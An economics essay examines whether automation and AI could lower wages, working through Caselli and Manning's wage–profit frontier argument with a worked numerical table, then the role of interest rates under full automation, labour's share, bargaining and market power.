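Caselli and Manning (2019), in *Robot Arithmetic*, allow for tools and find that new technology is unlikely to lower every worker's wage. The working-paper version, Caselli and Manning (2017), gives the proof for any number of consumer goods, materials and machines. The proof assumes constant returns, competition and an unchanged interest rate, and compares economies that have finished adjusting to their technology.

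1. Competition makes the price of each good equal its cost, which consists of wages, materials and the yearly cost of machines, including interest.
2. At the old wages and interest rate, a new method can only lower costs, because firms ignore methods that raise them.
3. Prices fall, and the savings spread to every good that uses the cheaper ones, including machines.
4. The same money wage therefore buys more.

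The argument is about the wage–profit frontier, which is the outer edge of the wage–profit curves of all available techniques. A new technique can move this frontier outwards but never inwards. The argument does not require adding different machines together.

For example, suppose a worker with the old technique produces 1 unit of output using 3 units of equipment, and a worker with the new technique produces 2 units using 8. Equipment loses 5% of its value each year, and a unit of it costs as much as a unit of output. If r is the interest rate, a firm using the old technique can pay a wage of 1 − 3(r + 0.05), and a firm using the new one can pay 2 − 8(r + 0.05).

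| Interest rate | Wage with old technique | Wage with new technique |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.73 | 1.28 |
| 10% | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| 15% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 20% | 0.25 | 0 |

If the interest rate stays at 4%, wages rise from 0.73 to 1.28. With many kinds of machines, the curves would bend and reverse capital deepening could occur, but a higher interest rate would still mean a lower wage.

With several types of worker, at least one type gains from automation, but others can lose. The average wage rises if investment goods (machines and buildings) do not become more expensive relative to consumer goods. This is because the extra output goes either to workers or to owners of capital, and new capital earns only what it adds to output. If investment goods get relatively cheaper, the return on existing capital falls, which leaves more for workers. If workers can freely change occupation, relative wages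 stay fixed and every type gains.

### What an AI boom could change

The constant interest rate is the assumption most at risk. Caselli and Manning see no clear reason for technology to raise the rate, but they compare economies that are not growing. In Korinek and Suh's model, savers require a return of 4% plus twice the growth rate of consumption, which is 8% when consumption grows by 2% a year and 40% when it grows by 18%. In the table, workers would be worse off than before the new technique if interest rose from 4% to more than about 11%. *The Labour Market Impact*, a set of slides on Caselli and Manning's work, points out that workers would then suffer from too little investment rather than too much.

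The assumption cannot hold under full automation. Suppose a unit of equipment could produce 0.35 units of output a year without workers. Investors would keep borrowing to buy equipment until interest reached 30%, and at that rate neither technique in the table would leave anything for wages. People could still earn money in jobs that need little equipment. The same mechanism explains the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's model, during which the interest rate rises from about 6% to 40%. Caselli and Manning accept that their comparison is poorly suited to robots that can do everything people do.

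The relative price of capital goods could also rise. In Caselli and Manning's counterexample, new technology makes machines much more useful for producing consumer goods but no easier to build. Owners of machines gain, and average wages can fall. AI chips of a given quality have been getting cheaper by about 27% a year, which favours workers, but shortages of memory and grid connections could raise the price of capital goods. The effect on wages depends on the price of all capital goods relative to consumer goods, which chip prices alone do not determine.

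### Labour's share, wages and interest

These three predictions depend on aggregation to different degrees. The prediction that labour's share eventually tends to zero depends on it least. Ray and Mookherjee derive this result from the self-replication condition, the technical possibility of automating every industry, patient savers, and demand that does not shift towards human work as people get richer. Real wages could still rise indefinitely in their model.

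How labour's share changes before full automation depends much more on the capital aggregate. In Yango's model, more AI capital lowers labour's share if the elasticity of substitution between AI and labour (σ) is above 1, but it lowers wages only if σ is above 1/α, where α is the exponent on other capital. With α at 0.35, wages rise while labour's share falls when σ is between 1 and about 2.9. These thresholds hold only if AI capital can be measured as a separate total and σ is constant.

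Whether wages will fall depends on what work the machines can do, what they cost, the interest rate, and whether workers still have tools and land. A detailed model could include all of these without combining capital into a single quantity K, but it would need future prices, which today's accounts don't contain. The wage collapse that Korinek and Suh model is therefore a real possibility, but its size and date are much less certain.

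The link between interest and growth under full automation can be derived without measuring total capital. Suppose capital owners receive all income and save a fraction s of it, and every capital stock grows at the rate g. If the capital is worth V and the interest rate is r, owners earn rV and save srV. Saving must equal new investment, gV, so r = g/s whatever the value of V. At 30% growth, the interest rate is 30% if owners reinvest everything and 60% if they reinvest half. Predictions of how much the interest rate would change during partial automation are less reliable, because they depend on how much capital firms want at each interest rate.

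### Bargaining and market power

Sraffa's followers argue that technology does not determine which point on the wage–profit frontier an economy reaches. Bargaining between workers and employers could determine it, or the interest rate set by banks. In Korinek and Suh's model, savers' patience determines the point.

Marginal products can also leave a wide range of wages open to bargaining. If every machine needs a fixed crew, an extra worker adds nothing, but losing one worker stops a machine. The wage could then be anywhere from zero to the value of the lost output. Over longer periods, firms can build different machines, which narrows the range.

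Market power can lower wages even where technology would raise them. Caselli and Manning find that at least one type of worker still gains when mark-ups of prices over costs are constant, but that rising mark-ups can overturn this result. If labour is the only cost, an increase in the mark-up from 10% to 30% cuts the real wage by 15%. Thompson and colleagues warn that owners of AI systems could gain enough political power to keep workers' pay from matching their marginal products.

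Once production needs no workers, as in Steedman's example, wage bargaining no longer affects total profits, but ownership, monopoly and taxes still determine who receives them. Restrepo suggests paying a universal income, or treating compute as a public resource and sharing its returns.
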